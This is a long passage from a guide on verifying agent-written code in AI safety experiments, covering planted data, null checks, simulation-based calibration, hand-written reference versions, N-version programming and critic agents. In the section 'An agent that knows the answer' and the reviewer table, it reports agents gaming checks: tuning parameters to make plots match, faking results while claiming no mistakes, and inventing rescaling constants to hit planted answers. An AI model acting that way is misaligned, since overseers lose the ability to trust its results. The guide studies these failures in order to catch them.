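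The researcher should also avoid planting values that can hide faults, such as a rate of exactly 50%. If the code swaps the two labels, model A's rate stays at 0.50, and only model B's rate, now 0.70, reveals the swap. The planted data can also show which formula the code used for the interval. If both models give misaligned answers on the same 40 prompts, the paired formula gives an interval of 0.117 to 0.283, while the textbook formula for unrelated samples gives 0.106 to 0.294. If only 30 prompts overlap, the average expected by chance, both formulas give the same interval, so the result doesn't show which one the code used.

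### Checking that nothing comes out of nothing

A null check would not catch the parser bug. If both models have a true rate of 0.30 and the parser loses a fifth of the misaligned answers, both reported rates are 0.24 and the difference is still zero. Null checks help catch the opposite fault, where the pipeline reports differences that don't exist.

Companies that run online experiments routinely use null checks called A/A tests, which compare a version of a product with itself. Microsoft's *p-Values for Your p-Values* recommends simulated A/A tests for validating the metrics that Microsoft's teams use in thousands of experiments a month. In a different post, Microsoft explains that when there is no effect, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5% of them fall below 0.05 and 0.1% below 0.001. Its analysts used this pattern to look for interference between experiments that ran at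 the same time. They calculated hundreds of thousands of p-values across four products, and the distribution for each product was very close to even.

For the example pipeline, the researcher can simulate 1,000 datasets in which both models have the same true rate of 13%. As in the real experiment, some prompts should draw misaligned answers from both models. `compare` stands for the pipeline's own function from step 7.

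```python
kinds = ["both", "only_a", "only_b", "neither"]
false_alarms = 0
for _ in range(1000):
    prompts = rng.choice(kinds, size=200, p=[0.06, 0.07, 0.07, 0.80])
    a = np.isin(prompts, ["both", "only_a"])
    b = np.isin(prompts, ["both", "only_b"])
    difference, standard_error = compare(a, b)
    false_alarms += abs(difference) > 1.96 * standard_error
```

The condition in the last line is true when the 95% interval excludes zero, or equivalently when p < 0.05. With correct code this should happen in about 50 of the 1,000 datasets. The count has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 6.9, so anything from 36 to 64 is normal. Correct code falls outside that range about once in 20 runs, and a second run with a new random seed usually shows whether the first count was due to chance.

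A count that is too low is also a warning. With the textbook formula for unrelated samples, only about a dozen of the 1,000 datasets would appear to show an effect, because the formula's intervals are too wide for paired data. A count far too high could mean that the code tries several analyses and keeps the best one. If a script tried nine unrelated filters on each dataset and reported the smallest p-value, about 370 datasets would appear to show an effect. Real filters overlap, so the count would be lower, but still well above 64.

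*t*-tests and most simple confidence intervals assume that averages follow a bell curve, which is only approximately true for small or skewed samples. *t-Testing the Waters* (2025) proposes checking the approximation with A/A tests resampled many times from the same data. If it holds, the p-values are evenly spread. Whether it holds is also a question in safety experiments on rare behaviors, where a model may misbehave on only two or three prompts out of 200.

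The simulation costs nothing because it calls no model, but it tests only step 7. The team can run a null check of the whole pipeline by sampling model A twice on the same 200 prompts and treating the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. This check gives only one p-value, and correct code will still report a significant difference in about one run in twenty.

### Two defects that passed the comparison of means

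One project in the report by Li and colleagues shows how a reasonable-looking check can pass faulty code. Andrew Bai and Andrew Ho had GPT-5.2 rewrite bayesm, a Bayesian statistics package used mainly in marketing and consumer choice research. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution of the parameter values that seem plausible before anyone sees the data. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, the distribution of values that remain plausible afterward. The posterior usually has no simple formula, so a program called a sampler produces thousands of random draws from it, and the researcher uses their average and spread.

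Bai and Ho could compare the rewrite's results with those of the original package. They also tested the new code on known cases, and it reproduced a published marketing study and a well-known analysis of digital-camera choices by 332 people. They counted a result as a failure if the average of the new draws differed from that of the reference draws by more than a quarter of the posterior's standard deviation.

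Bai and Ho then had the agent add two kinds of sampler that the original package doesn't have. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) moves through the possible parameter values in steps, guided by the slope of the posterior. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) is a version of HMC that automatically chooses how many steps to take before each draw. They therefore compared the new samplers with the rewrite's standard sampler on simulated data. Both new samplers were faulty, but their averages stayed well within the limit of 0.25 standard deviations from the standard sampler's. In a model with four coefficients, the largest gap was 0.071 standard deviations for HMC and 0.095 for NUTS. With eight coefficients, the gaps were 0.090 and 0.071, and both new samplers were more efficient than the standard one.

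HMC works well only with a rough estimate of the posterior's width for each parameter, so that it can take long steps along wide parameters and short steps along narrow ones. The function that supplied this estimate should have returned a number proportional to the posterior variance, but it returned one divided by the variance, which made wide parameters look narrow and vice versa. In the two test models, all parameters had roughly the same width, so every estimate was wrong by about the same factor, and the sampler's automatic tuning of its overall step size canceled the error.

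The fault appeared when Bai and Ho switched to a negative binomial regression, in which one parameter's posterior was about nine times wider than the others. Its variance was therefore about 81 times larger, but the function supplied estimates in a ratio of 1 to 81 instead of 81 to 1. The wide parameter barely moved during the run. The steps for the narrow parameters were too long, so consecutive draws landed on opposite sides of their posteriors. As a result, the formula for effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would contain the same information, gave about 3.6 times the actual number of draws for HMC. Neither new sampler met the convergence criteria, although the standard one did.

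Bai and Ho confirmed the cause by comparing the learned estimates with the true posterior variances, and found that each estimate was the inverse of the correct value. They also set the sampler to ignore the estimates, which let it take steps 30 times longer and come close to converging after only 4,000 draws. When they corrected the function, the model converged.

The other defect was in the way NUTS built its path between draws. It biased a covariance, which in this model describes how people's preferences vary together. The comparisons had looked only at averages, and a sampler can get those right while it gets a covariance wrong, so the defect passed all of them. Simulation-based calibration, a more thorough planted-effect check, exposed it. (A separate extension of the package, HART, had defects that a comparison with its original brought to light.)

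### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, developed the procedure to test samplers without knowing the true posterior. It plants a different known value each time and repeats the check many times:

1. Draw a "true" parameter value at random from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset using that value.
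3. Run the sampler on the dataset and collect, say, 99 draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 draws are smaller than the true value. This count, from 0 to 99, is the rank of the true value.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times and plot the ranks in a histogram.

If the sampler is correct, the histogram is flat. Given the simulated data, the true value and the 99 draws come from the same distribution, so the true value is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among them. The check doesn't require knowing what the posterior looks like.

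A histogram is never perfectly flat, so the procedure includes a band that shows the normal variation. With 1,000 repetitions and neighboring ranks grouped in pairs, there are 50 bars with about 20 repetitions in each, which is the number per bar that Talts and colleagues recommend. A correct sampler should keep about 99% of the bars between 10 and 32. The shape of the histogram also gives a hint about the fault:

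| Shape of the histogram | What is probably wrong |
|---|---|
| Hump in the middle | The computed posterior is too wide |
| High at both ends, low in the middle | The computed posterior is too narrow |
| Tilted toward high ranks | The draws are too small on average |
| Tilted toward low ranks | The draws are too large on average |
| Sharp spikes at the edges | Successive draws are too similar to each other |

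*Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based calibration* (2025) interprets the first two shapes the same way in an application to spatial statistics. The last shape may not indicate a bug. Many samplers produce each draw by moving a short way from the previous one, which can cause the spikes. Keeping only every tenth draw, for example, often removes them.

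One planted value would not be enough. Talts and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which the prior and the measurement error both have a variance of 1. The planted value is 0 and the simulated measurement happens to be 2.1. The correct posterior is centered on 1.05 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the planted value lies 1.5 standard deviations from the center. Faulty code that uses variances of 10 gives a posterior with the same center but a standard deviation of 2.24. The planted value is then only half a standard deviation from the center, which makes the faulty code look better than the correct code. (The paper prints the variances, 0.5 and 5, as standard deviations.) Over many repetitions, the faulty code would produce a hump in the middle of the histogram.

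In the bayesm project, the histogram for the covariance was tilted, and it became flat after Bai and Ho corrected how NUTS built its path. They then ran the procedure on every corrected sampler, with 500 to 1,000 repetitions per model, and all the histograms were consistent with being flat.

Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, point out that a sampler that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior will pass if the check ranks only the parameters. The true value also came from the prior, so its rank is still evenly spread. They recommend also ranking a quantity that depends on the data, such as the likelihood, which measures how well a parameter value explains the data. When the check fails, the fault could be in the code that simulates the data, the statistical model or the sampler. Passing is no evidence that the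 model suits the real data.

Calibration also takes a lot of computation, because researchers have to run the sampler hundreds of times before applying it to the real data. Talts and colleagues used up to 10,000 repetitions on computing clusters, which took a few hours at most, and they note that even a few simulations catch large problems.

Many safety experiments don't use a Bayesian sampler, but the same idea works for any interval. In the example pipeline, the researcher can simulate 1,000 datasets with a true difference of six points and count how often the 95% interval from step 7 contains that value. The count should be about 950, and would normally fall between 936 and 964. If the agent had used 1.64 instead of 1.96 in the formula, the count would be about 900. This error doesn't affect the reported difference, so checking only the difference would never find it.

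### When the planted data are too clean

Planted data contain only the problems someone thought of. Ewels tested RustQC first on minimal examples, then on real public sequencing data from several organisms. He relied on comparing its output with that of the original tools rather than reviewing the code line by line. Many edge cases appeared only at realistic scale, and he concluded that small datasets were not enough. The first version took days, but making its output match the originals' took another month.

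In another project from the report by Li and colleagues, a speed gain was also smaller on real data. An agent made hifiasm, a program that assembles genomes, 25.1% faster on simulated data held out during development and 14.7% faster on real human data.

One remedy is to plant the effect in real data, as HelixForge does with DNA mutations. This preserves the sequencing machine's own errors and quirks. But planting can leave a pattern that a program under test could use to find the mutations. BamSurgeon, the older tool for the same job, left one in nearly all the reads (short pieces of sequenced DNA) it edited, because it processes them a second time. HelixForge reduced the number of reads with this pattern from about 1,971 per run to fewer than one.

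Misaligned answers that a team writes itself tend to be more blatant than those a fine-tuned model produces, so the judge may label all of them correctly and still miss half the real ones. The judge may also reply to them more tidily, leaving no unreadable verdicts to expose the parser bug. The planted-effect check described above therefore uses real answers and sends them through the real judge.

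A check also covers only the code its input passes through and the outputs it compares. Mishra-Sharma found that the agent had for a while tested the cosmology program with only one set of physical parameters, which greatly reduced the number of bugs it could find. The developers who rewrote STAR, the RNA-matching program, compared five properties of each match, not including its quality score, and reached more than 99.8% agreement on 10,000 sequences. When they ran the new version in a full analysis workflow, they found that it added 33 to every quality score, which doubled the reported average quality.

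The planted answers in the example have the same kind of gap. Every prompt has an answer from both models, so the check would miss the inner join that dropped 30 unanswered prompts. Replacing ten of model B's harmless answers with empty ones would expose the error without changing the expected rates, because the team counts an empty answer as not misaligned. A researcher can also break the pipeline on purpose, as in mutation testing, to see which faults the check misses.

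### An agent that knows the answer

Agents can fit code to a planted answer just as they fit it to visible tests. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026) describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a theoretical physics calculation without touching a file himself. He found the model had been "adjusting parameters to make plots match rather than finding actual errors." After a couple more days, he asked it to check its work and it reported no further mistakes, but it was still faking results. In the hifiasm project, the agent's early proposals included fixing the size of data structures to suit the small development dataset.

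The easiest way to cheat on the planted answers would look like a reasonable correction. An agent that gets rates of 0.40 and 0.24 where it expects 0.50 and 0.30 could divide both by 0.8 "to adjust for unreadable replies." Both rates and their difference would then match exactly. But if one in ten of the judge's verdicts is unreadable in the next batch, instead of one in five, the same code reports 0.56 and 0.34.

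The researcher should therefore treat the planted counts like a held-out test. When the check fails, the researcher can tell the agent which step lost the answers, but not what the final number should be. After the agent fixes the code, the researcher repeats the check with different planted counts, such as 82 and 37, and a different mix of empty and awkward answers. The diff for the fix is also worth reading in full. A parser fix should change `parse_verdict`, and a new constant in the rate formula needs an explanation.

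## Rewriting a critical component by hand

A researcher can also check a component on real data, where nobody knows the correct output, by comparing its results with those of a reference implementation. This is a separate version of the component that the researcher trusts enough to use as a check. It is usually short and slow, and a person writes it without looking at the agent's code. If the two versions disagree on the same input, at least one is wrong or the specification allows both results.

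No published study seems to measure how often this method catches errors in safety experiments. The evidence below comes from computational biology, statistics, physics and software engineering. In several cases, the second version was an existing older program.

### Components worth writing twice

A second version takes time, so it is mainly worth writing for code that is short, determines the reported number, and can be wrong without looking wrong. Four components of safety experiments usually fit this description:

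| Component | A mistake that looks normal | What the hand-written version does |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Divides by the wrong total | Counts the misaligned answers in a loop |
| Parser | Labels an unreadable reply "not misaligned" | Nothing automatic: a person reads the replies and types the labels |
| Loss | Includes the prompt's tokens as well as the answer's | Adds up the loss for one training example, token by token |
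| Intervention on activations | Changes the neighboring layer | Runs one prompt up to the chosen layer, adds the vector at one position, and runs the rest |

The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. In the example pipeline, the fine-tuning that produced models A and B uses it, and that happens before step 1. If the loss is wrong, steps 1 to 8 will still measure A and B correctly, but A and B won't be the models the team meant to train.

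Layer numbers are easy to confuse because software counts layers in different ways. Transformers, a widely used Python library for language models, numbers both its list of saved activations and its list of layers from zero. The activations list begins with the input embeddings, so its entry 12 is the output of the twelfth layer, but layer 12 in the list of layers is the thirteenth. An agent could extract a steering vector from entry 12 of the activations and add it to the output of layer 12, one layer too late. A researcher who writes the intervention separately has to decide which layer "12" means.

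Rewriting by hand is poorly suited to step 4 of the pipeline, because most of that step runs on the judge model provider's systems and a second script would send them the same request.

### How to write the second version

The researcher writes the component from the specification without looking at the agent's code. Konstantinou and colleagues found that language models write weaker tests after seeing faulty code, and people probably also find a coding choice more natural once they have read it.

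In his post for Fred Hutch, Matsen describes writing a model component in a "horribly slow but obviously correct way" with nested for loops, and using its output to test a fast version. Suppose the team extends the experiment and samples several answers per prompt, because a single answer says little about how often a prompt draws misaligned ones. A slow version of the metric could look like this:

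```python
rates = []
for prompt_id in prompt_ids:
    misaligned = 0
    total = 0
    for answer in answers:
        if answer["prompt_id"] == prompt_id:
            total += 1
            if answer["label"] == "misaligned":
                misaligned += 1
    rates.append(misaligned / total)
print(sum(rates) / len(rates))
```

An agent would probably write this as one line with a table library. The handwritten loop searches the whole list of answers again for every prompt, but with a few thousand answers it still finishes in seconds. Each line does one thing, so a colleague can check it without knowing the library. The loop also avoids the library's defaults. If both versions called the same library function, they would share any default that the specification doesn't mention.

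Matsen's other method is to write a very readable special-case version for a small subset of the data, check it carefully, and then make sure that the full pipeline gives the same results for that subset. In the original example, the subset could be ten of the 200 prompts and the 20 answers to them, including an empty answer and one with an unreadable verdict. The researcher reads the judge's replies, types the labels into a spreadsheet and matches the answers by eye. If only A's answer is misaligned on three prompts and only B's is misaligned on one, the difference is 0.20 and its standard error is √(4 − 4/10)/10, or 0.19. Ten prompts are too few to tell which model is worse, but the pipeline should reproduce both numbers exactly.

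For mathematical code, Matsen also has an agent translate the program back into mathematical notation. If the code in step 7 had used the textbook formula for unrelated samples, the translation would contain *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* for each model, and neither *b* nor *c*. A researcher who had written down the paired formula would see the difference at once. The translation can be wrong, because the agent may write down what the code was supposed to compute instead of what it actually computes.

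### Comparing item by item

Comparing only the final numbers misses errors that cancel out. Suppose the agent's parser and the researcher's own labels both find 32 misaligned answers from model A. The parser may have missed four misaligned answers and wrongly flagged four harmless ones. Comparing all 200 labels would show these eight differences. They matter even though the rate is right, because they can change *b* and *c* and may not cancel out in the next batch.

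As with planted data, the researcher sets the tolerance before the comparison. The tolerance is zero for labels and counts. For losses and logits, the researcher can choose it by running the hand-written version in two numerical precisions and measuring how much the results differ.

The report by Li and colleagues describes a project in which agents moved MHCflurry, a program that predicts which protein fragments immune cells can detect, from one machine-learning library to another. Its developers compared the old and new predictions for 315 combinations of inputs and required the differences to be small in both absolute and relative terms. A relative limit of 0.1% is too strict for values near zero, where rounding error alone can exceed it, while a single absolute limit may be too loose for small values and too strict for large ones. Many of the discrepancies arose because networks that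 looked the same in both libraries had different defaults, for instance in how they padded the edges of their input.

Some differences between a rewrite and the original are legitimate. STAR, a program that matches RNA sequences to a genome, sometimes finds several equally good positions for a sequence and picks the main one at random. When rustar-aligner's developers compared their replacement with STAR, they left out these ties because no rewrite can reproduce a random choice. A safety team should likewise compare two scorers on the same saved answers instead of sampling new ones for each.

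When items differ, the researcher picks one and looks for the first intermediate value on which the two versions disagree.

The rustar-aligner project stalled at about 90% agreement with STAR because several bugs interacted. Fixing one often lowered the overall agreement, and the agent then undid the fix. The project's developers let the agent add debugging output to both STAR's source code and the new program, and traced individual sequences through both. They also had to accept temporary drops in agreement while they fixed the bugs one by one.

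One recurring mistake was a `>=` where STAR has `>`. The two differ only when the compared values are equal, so most sequences came out the same. Tracing also helped when the agent had based decisions on code that STAR doesn't use for short sequences. Editing that code didn't change STAR's output, so the agent had to look elsewhere.

Final agreement was 99.815% for sequences read from one end and 99.883% for those read from both ends. Every sequence that matched in one program also matched in the other. But besides the inflated quality scores, the full analysis workflow revealed faults in output that the comparison had not covered. The new program counted some unmatched sequences in the wrong category and dropped fields that a later program needed to estimate gene activity. A comparison of two misalignment scorers can miss faults in the same way if it covers the labels but not, for example,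 the prompt identifiers that step 6 needs.

### When both versions are right

For the earlier metric with several answers per prompt, the team runs both versions on a small test case with two prompts. An interrupted run left the saved file uneven, with 10 answers to one prompt and 90 to the other.

| | Misaligned | Answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Prompt 2 | 9 | 90 | 10% |
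| Agent's version, all answers pooled | 14 | 100 | 14% |
| Hand-written version, mean of the two rates | | | 30% |

The two versions produce the same 100 labels and the same counts for each prompt, and first differ when they combine results across prompts. The agent's code gives every answer the same weight, so prompt 2 counts nine times as much as prompt 1, while the handwritten loop gives every prompt the same weight. Neither version has a bug. The specification was "report the misalignment rate," and nobody had noticed that this could mean two things.

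The right choice depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. If the number of answers per prompt reflects how often users ask each question, the pooled rate estimates how often a user receives a misaligned answer. In this example, the number of answers per prompt depends on when the run was interrupted, so the pooled rate does too. The mean of the per-prompt rates doesn't, although the 50% for prompt 1 is uncertain because it comes from only ten answers.

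The choice between pooling all the answers and averaging the per-prompt rates can reverse the comparison between the models. Suppose the miniature contains 90 answers from model B to prompt 1, of which 36 are misaligned, and 10 to prompt 2, none of them misaligned. B's pooled rate is 36%, against 14% for A. But A has the higher rate on both prompts, 50% against 40% on the first and 10% against 0% on the second, so its mean rate is also higher, at 30% against 20%. Pooling makes B look worse only because most of B's answers are to the prompt that draws more misaligned answers from both models.

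The two methods always agree when every prompt has the same number of answers. A test with ten answers per prompt would therefore pass whichever method the code used, and the difference would appear only when some answers were missing. The same choice can arise in a loss function. Averaging over all tokens in a batch gives long training examples more weight than short ones, while averaging within each example first weights them equally.

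The loop divides by zero and stops the program if a prompt has no answers, so the team also has to decide whether to sample that prompt again or leave it out. The pooled version would have skipped the prompt silently. The team should write both decisions into the specification before changing either program, and then turn the two-prompt case into a test that the agent can't edit.

### A correlation of 0.991

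In the report by Li and colleagues, Bai and Ho's version of HART shows how a summary of agreement can look excellent while most of the items fail. HART extends bayesm, the statistics package for studying consumer choice. It estimates how each person's preferences depend on characteristics such as age or income, using many small decision trees instead of assuming a straight-line relation. The model shrinks the trees' effects toward zero to keep them from fitting noise.

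Bai and Ho ran the agent's version and the original on the same example, a dataset of 946 bank customers. Each version predicted 14 coefficients per customer, which measure how strongly each feature of an offer affects that customer's choice. The correlation between the two sets of predictions was 0.991. The agent's version also found most of the difference between customer groups that the example is meant to show. It put that difference at 1.91, where the original gave 2.10, while a linear model found almost none (0.11).

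They then compared each coefficient's average across customers with the original's, allowing a difference of up to 0.25 of the original's standard deviation, the limit they used throughout the project. Eleven of the 14 coefficients differed by more than that. The coefficient for a bank in another state, which the example focuses on, was off by −1.20.

A correlation can miss such gaps because it doesn't change when every value in one list is shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive factor. The lists 1, 2, 3 and 11, 12, 13 have a correlation of exactly 1. A single correlation across 14 coefficients of different typical sizes can be high merely because the same coefficients are large in both versions.

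The cause was one constant. In the original, the amount of shrinkage depends on a covariance matrix that the model keeps estimating as it runs, so each coefficient shrinks in proportion to its own scale. The agent had replaced this rule with a single fixed number, `leaf_precision`, for all 14 coefficients. Bai and Ho varied the number and measured R², the share of the differences between customers that the model explains, for the out-of-state coefficient:

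| Version | R² |
|---|---|
| Agent's, stronger shrinkage | 0.063 |
| Agent's, default | 0.152 |
| Agent's, weaker shrinkage | 0.272 |
| Original | 0.214 |

Some value between the last two settings would have matched the original's R² for this coefficient, and an agent told to close the gap could have searched for it. But no single value suits every coefficient, and none of the reruns brought all 14 within the limit. Using 60 trees lowered R² to 0.129 and took 9.4 times as long. Changing only the random seed also changed the number of coefficients outside the limit, so the count of eleven is approximate. Once the code used the covariance matrix again, changing the old constant had no effect on R², and the corrected version passed simulation-based calibration.

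A second defect made the program 3.6 times slower than the original. The agents had reused a bayesm routine that rebuilds a large matrix at every step, and the computation required grows with the square of the number of columns. The standard package uses only a few columns, but HART needed 44. After the fix, the new version was about 2.6 times faster than the original.

Steering code can go wrong in the same way as the shrinkage. The specification may set a steering vector's strength relative to the typical size of the activations at each layer, but an agent may instead use a fixed number that happens to suit layer 12. A comparison at layer 12 would not reveal the error. If activations at layer 24 are three times as large, the vector there will have only a third of the specified strength, and the team might conclude that steering doesn't work in later layers. The hand-written version should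 therefore cover at least two layers, and the comparison should report each layer separately.

### How independent are two versions?

Agreement between two versions is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to contain the same mistake. Suppose the agent and the researcher each get a component wrong one time in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in one case in 100. But if half of each one's errors come from a shared cause, such as an unclear sentence in the specification, both are wrong in about five cases in 100.

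Engineers once hoped that separately written programs would rarely make the same mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the computer accepts the output that most versions produce. Some engineers also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and accepting matching outputs as correct without any other check.

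In the mid-1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile program and told them not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their output with that of a separate, heavily tested program.

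Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99% of the inputs. If their errors had been unrelated, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs, given their individual failure rates. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot the angle of 180 degrees.

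Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and they did not conclude that separate versions are useless. Supporters of N-version programming still attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing the experiment.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) supports the original finding for agents. The study used the same specification with 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. Two or more of the 48 failed together on 429 inputs, while unrelated errors would have led to about 115. Using different agents didn't prevent this. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which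 both programs had failures, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the shared failures came from one piece of geometry. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the triangle is long and flat, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains the points. Ron and colleagues blame weaknesses in the specification for most of the errors, whereas Knight and Leveson thought none of their shared faults came from an unclear specification. The circle condition seems more difficult than ambiguous, but Ron and colleagues also found that the specification was ambiguous about which of two angles to compare with a threshold.

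Taking the majority result from three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that accounted for more than half of all failures.

The benefit also depends on which models write the versions. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems. A majority vote among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the versions' errors were unrelated. When all versions came from the same model, the share fell below 30%. Changing the programming language or prompt style mattered much less than changing the model.

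More capable models may still make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes are more alike when the models are individually more accurate, and when they share a developer or a base architecture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors. It gives the usual figure for human forecasters as 0.1 to 0.3. This suggests that a person is a better choice than another model to write the second version of the code, but results from forecasting may not apply to programming. No study seems to have measured how often a researcher and an agent make the same mistake in the same piece of code.

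A researcher can reduce the overlap by using a different method as well as a different author. For the interval in step 7, the second version can skip the formula and resample the prompts. In this code, `a` and `b` contain a 1 for each prompt with a misaligned answer from that model and a 0 for the others:

```python
differences = []
for _ in range(10_000):
    sample = rng.choice(200, size=200)
    differences.append(a[sample].mean() - b[sample].mean())
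print(np.std(differences))
```

Each round draws 200 prompts at random with replacement and keeps the two models' answers to each prompt together. The standard deviation of the 10,000 differences estimates the standard error. With the counts from the original example, it should be close to the 2.6 percentage points given by the paired formula, while the formula for unrelated samples gives 3.3. Chance moves the resampled value by only about 0.02 points, so a tolerance of 0.1 is easily enough to tell which formula the code used. A researcher who misremembered the formula could still write the resampling code correctly.

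### An omission copied from the source

Two versions can also share a mistake because their authors read the same paper. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* describes such a case from work on TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through the materials of a fusion reactor. A developer asked Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, to implement a published model of how an irradiated ceramic releases tritium as it heats up.

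Radiation creates defects in the material that trap tritium. Heating repairs the defects and frees the tritium. The published equation for trapped tritium was missing the term for this release, and the agent left it out too. As a result, the simulation kept too much tritium in the traps and didn't respond properly to defect repair.

Automated checks alone missed the omission, and the developers found it only through critical human review and extensive testing. They conclude that an agent implementing a published description tends to reproduce the description's errors, while a person can reason beyond the document. Here, a reviewer could ask where the tritium goes when its trap disappears.

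A second version written from that paper could have matched the agent's code exactly, and both would have been wrong, because the equation in the paper was incomplete. The same thing can happen when a safety team reuses a published metric. Suppose a paper defines the misalignment rate as the share of misaligned answers but doesn't mention that its authors excluded incoherent ones. A researcher and an agent who both follow the text will include the incoherent answers and agree on every item. Running both versions on the paper's released answers would reveal the problem, because neither would give the published rate.

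## Using other agents as reviewers

Rewriting by hand is practical for only a few functions, but an agent can read a whole pipeline in minutes and is easy to run again. Researchers therefore also use critic agents, which look for faults in another agent's code, runs or reports.

### What each reviewer sees

The five common set-ups differ mainly in what the reviewer gets to read, which limits what it can find.

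| Set-up | What the reviewer sees | A fault it could find in the example pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The diff and the specification | The join that drops 30 prompts |
| Critic after the run | The code, the outputs and the report | "Model A is clearly worse," above an interval that includes zero |
| Critic during the run | Each step as the agent takes it | A stand-in for the judge model, at the moment the agent writes it |
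| Another developer's model | The transcript, with every command and failed attempt | "All verdicts validated," with no validation in the log |
| Several agents repeating the analysis | The data and the question, but not the first agent's code | A result that depends on the interval formula |

A fresh agent session is the reviewer that needs the least preparation. In *How I use AI agents to write code*, the programmer Lawson (2025) describes using one to check a refactoring, which should reorganize code without changing what it does. He closes the agent's session, starts a new one, has it compare the code with the main version, and asks, "This is supposed to be a pure refactor. Is it really though?" In his experience, agents tend to add small "fixes" while refactoring, such as an extra check for missing values, which go against the original intent.

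Lawson repeats the same prompt in new sessions until he is sure no bugs remain. He gets better results when the agent doesn't know the code is his, presumably because it would otherwise flatter him. He calls the method "shockingly effective," but he gives no counts and his experience comes from ordinary software.

In the example pipeline, a fresh session that saw only the 420-line diff would probably accept the new `merge` line. To find the fault, the reviewer also needs the specification, with its rule on empty answers. The instruction might read:

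> This diff should make the judge calls faster and leave every reported number unchanged. The specification is in `spec.md`. List each line that could change which rows reach the final table or how the code counts them.

Goodfire uses some critic agents to read finished experiments and list errors, flaws in the method and other limitations. Others watch for shortcuts during a run and intervene through hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at fixed points in a session. Researchers can also chat with a critic about another model's session. In one case, GPT-5 read the transcript of a Claude Code session and spotted an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. These examples come from one company, without figures on how often the critics were right.

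An agent that reviews work after the run needs an orderly record of it. Goodfire found that agents working with scripts often leave near-duplicate files, with names like `run_analysis_new.py` and `run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py`, so a reviewer has to work out which one produced the figure. Goodfire's own agents work in notebooks, which keep code, output and notes together, and each notebook's name includes the time and a description.

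In a finance and management study, *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had agents test how far the results of ten published papers depend on choices in the analysis. One agent wrote the code, and a separate agent compared it with the approved list of analyses and the raw data. The pipeline could not continue while any serious fault remained open. Across the ten papers, the reviewer recorded five faults that made the results untrustworthy and about 40 other major ones.

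Most of the faults were ordinary engineering problems, but two would have produced plausible numbers. In one, an agent had labeled an invalid procedure a randomization test. In the other, the real effect had leaked into a placebo test, a form of null check. The reviewing agent found both before people reviewed the same files. Gao and Xiao don't estimate how many faults it missed.

### A reviewer that reruns the experiment

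The most detailed test of a reviewing agent comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that overlaps with AI safety and tries to explain a model's behavior by the parts inside it. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a reviewer called MechEvalAgent on top of Claude Code. (Xiaoyan Bai, the first author, is not the Andrew Bai of the bayesm project.) It receives the instructions, plan, code, data and report of a study, and gives a pass or fail on up to 23 items:

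| Dimension | Items | What the agent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 9 | Whether the plan, code, results and conclusions match, and whether the report states its uncertainty |
| Reproducibility | 11 | Whether the code runs and computes what the report describes, and whether a new run gives the same results |
| Generalizability | 3 | Whether the finding holds for another model or new data, and whether a new method works on a similar task |

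For the reproducibility check, a new session of the same model repeats the experiment from the plan and a description of the code. It can't see the report, so it can't copy the conclusions or work backward from the numbers. Another agent then compares the original and new results, allowing a 5% deviation, and looks for information the new session may have remembered from training.

Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 studies. People wrote ten of them, and an agent wrote the other 20, ten replicating known papers and ten exploring open questions. Three of the paper's authors served as human experts, dividing the studies among themselves and working through the same checklist. They took 2.2 hours per study on average. MechEvalAgent usually took under half an hour for agent-written studies and about an hour for human-written ones.

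The experts found 87 faults. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported another 51 that the experts had missed. (Charts in the paper that split the faults by dimension imply totals of 69 out of 86, with 68 extra.) Most of the extra faults concerned reproducibility, which takes people the longest to check. In one study, the report gave a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, with no mention of this, and the human expert had not noticed.

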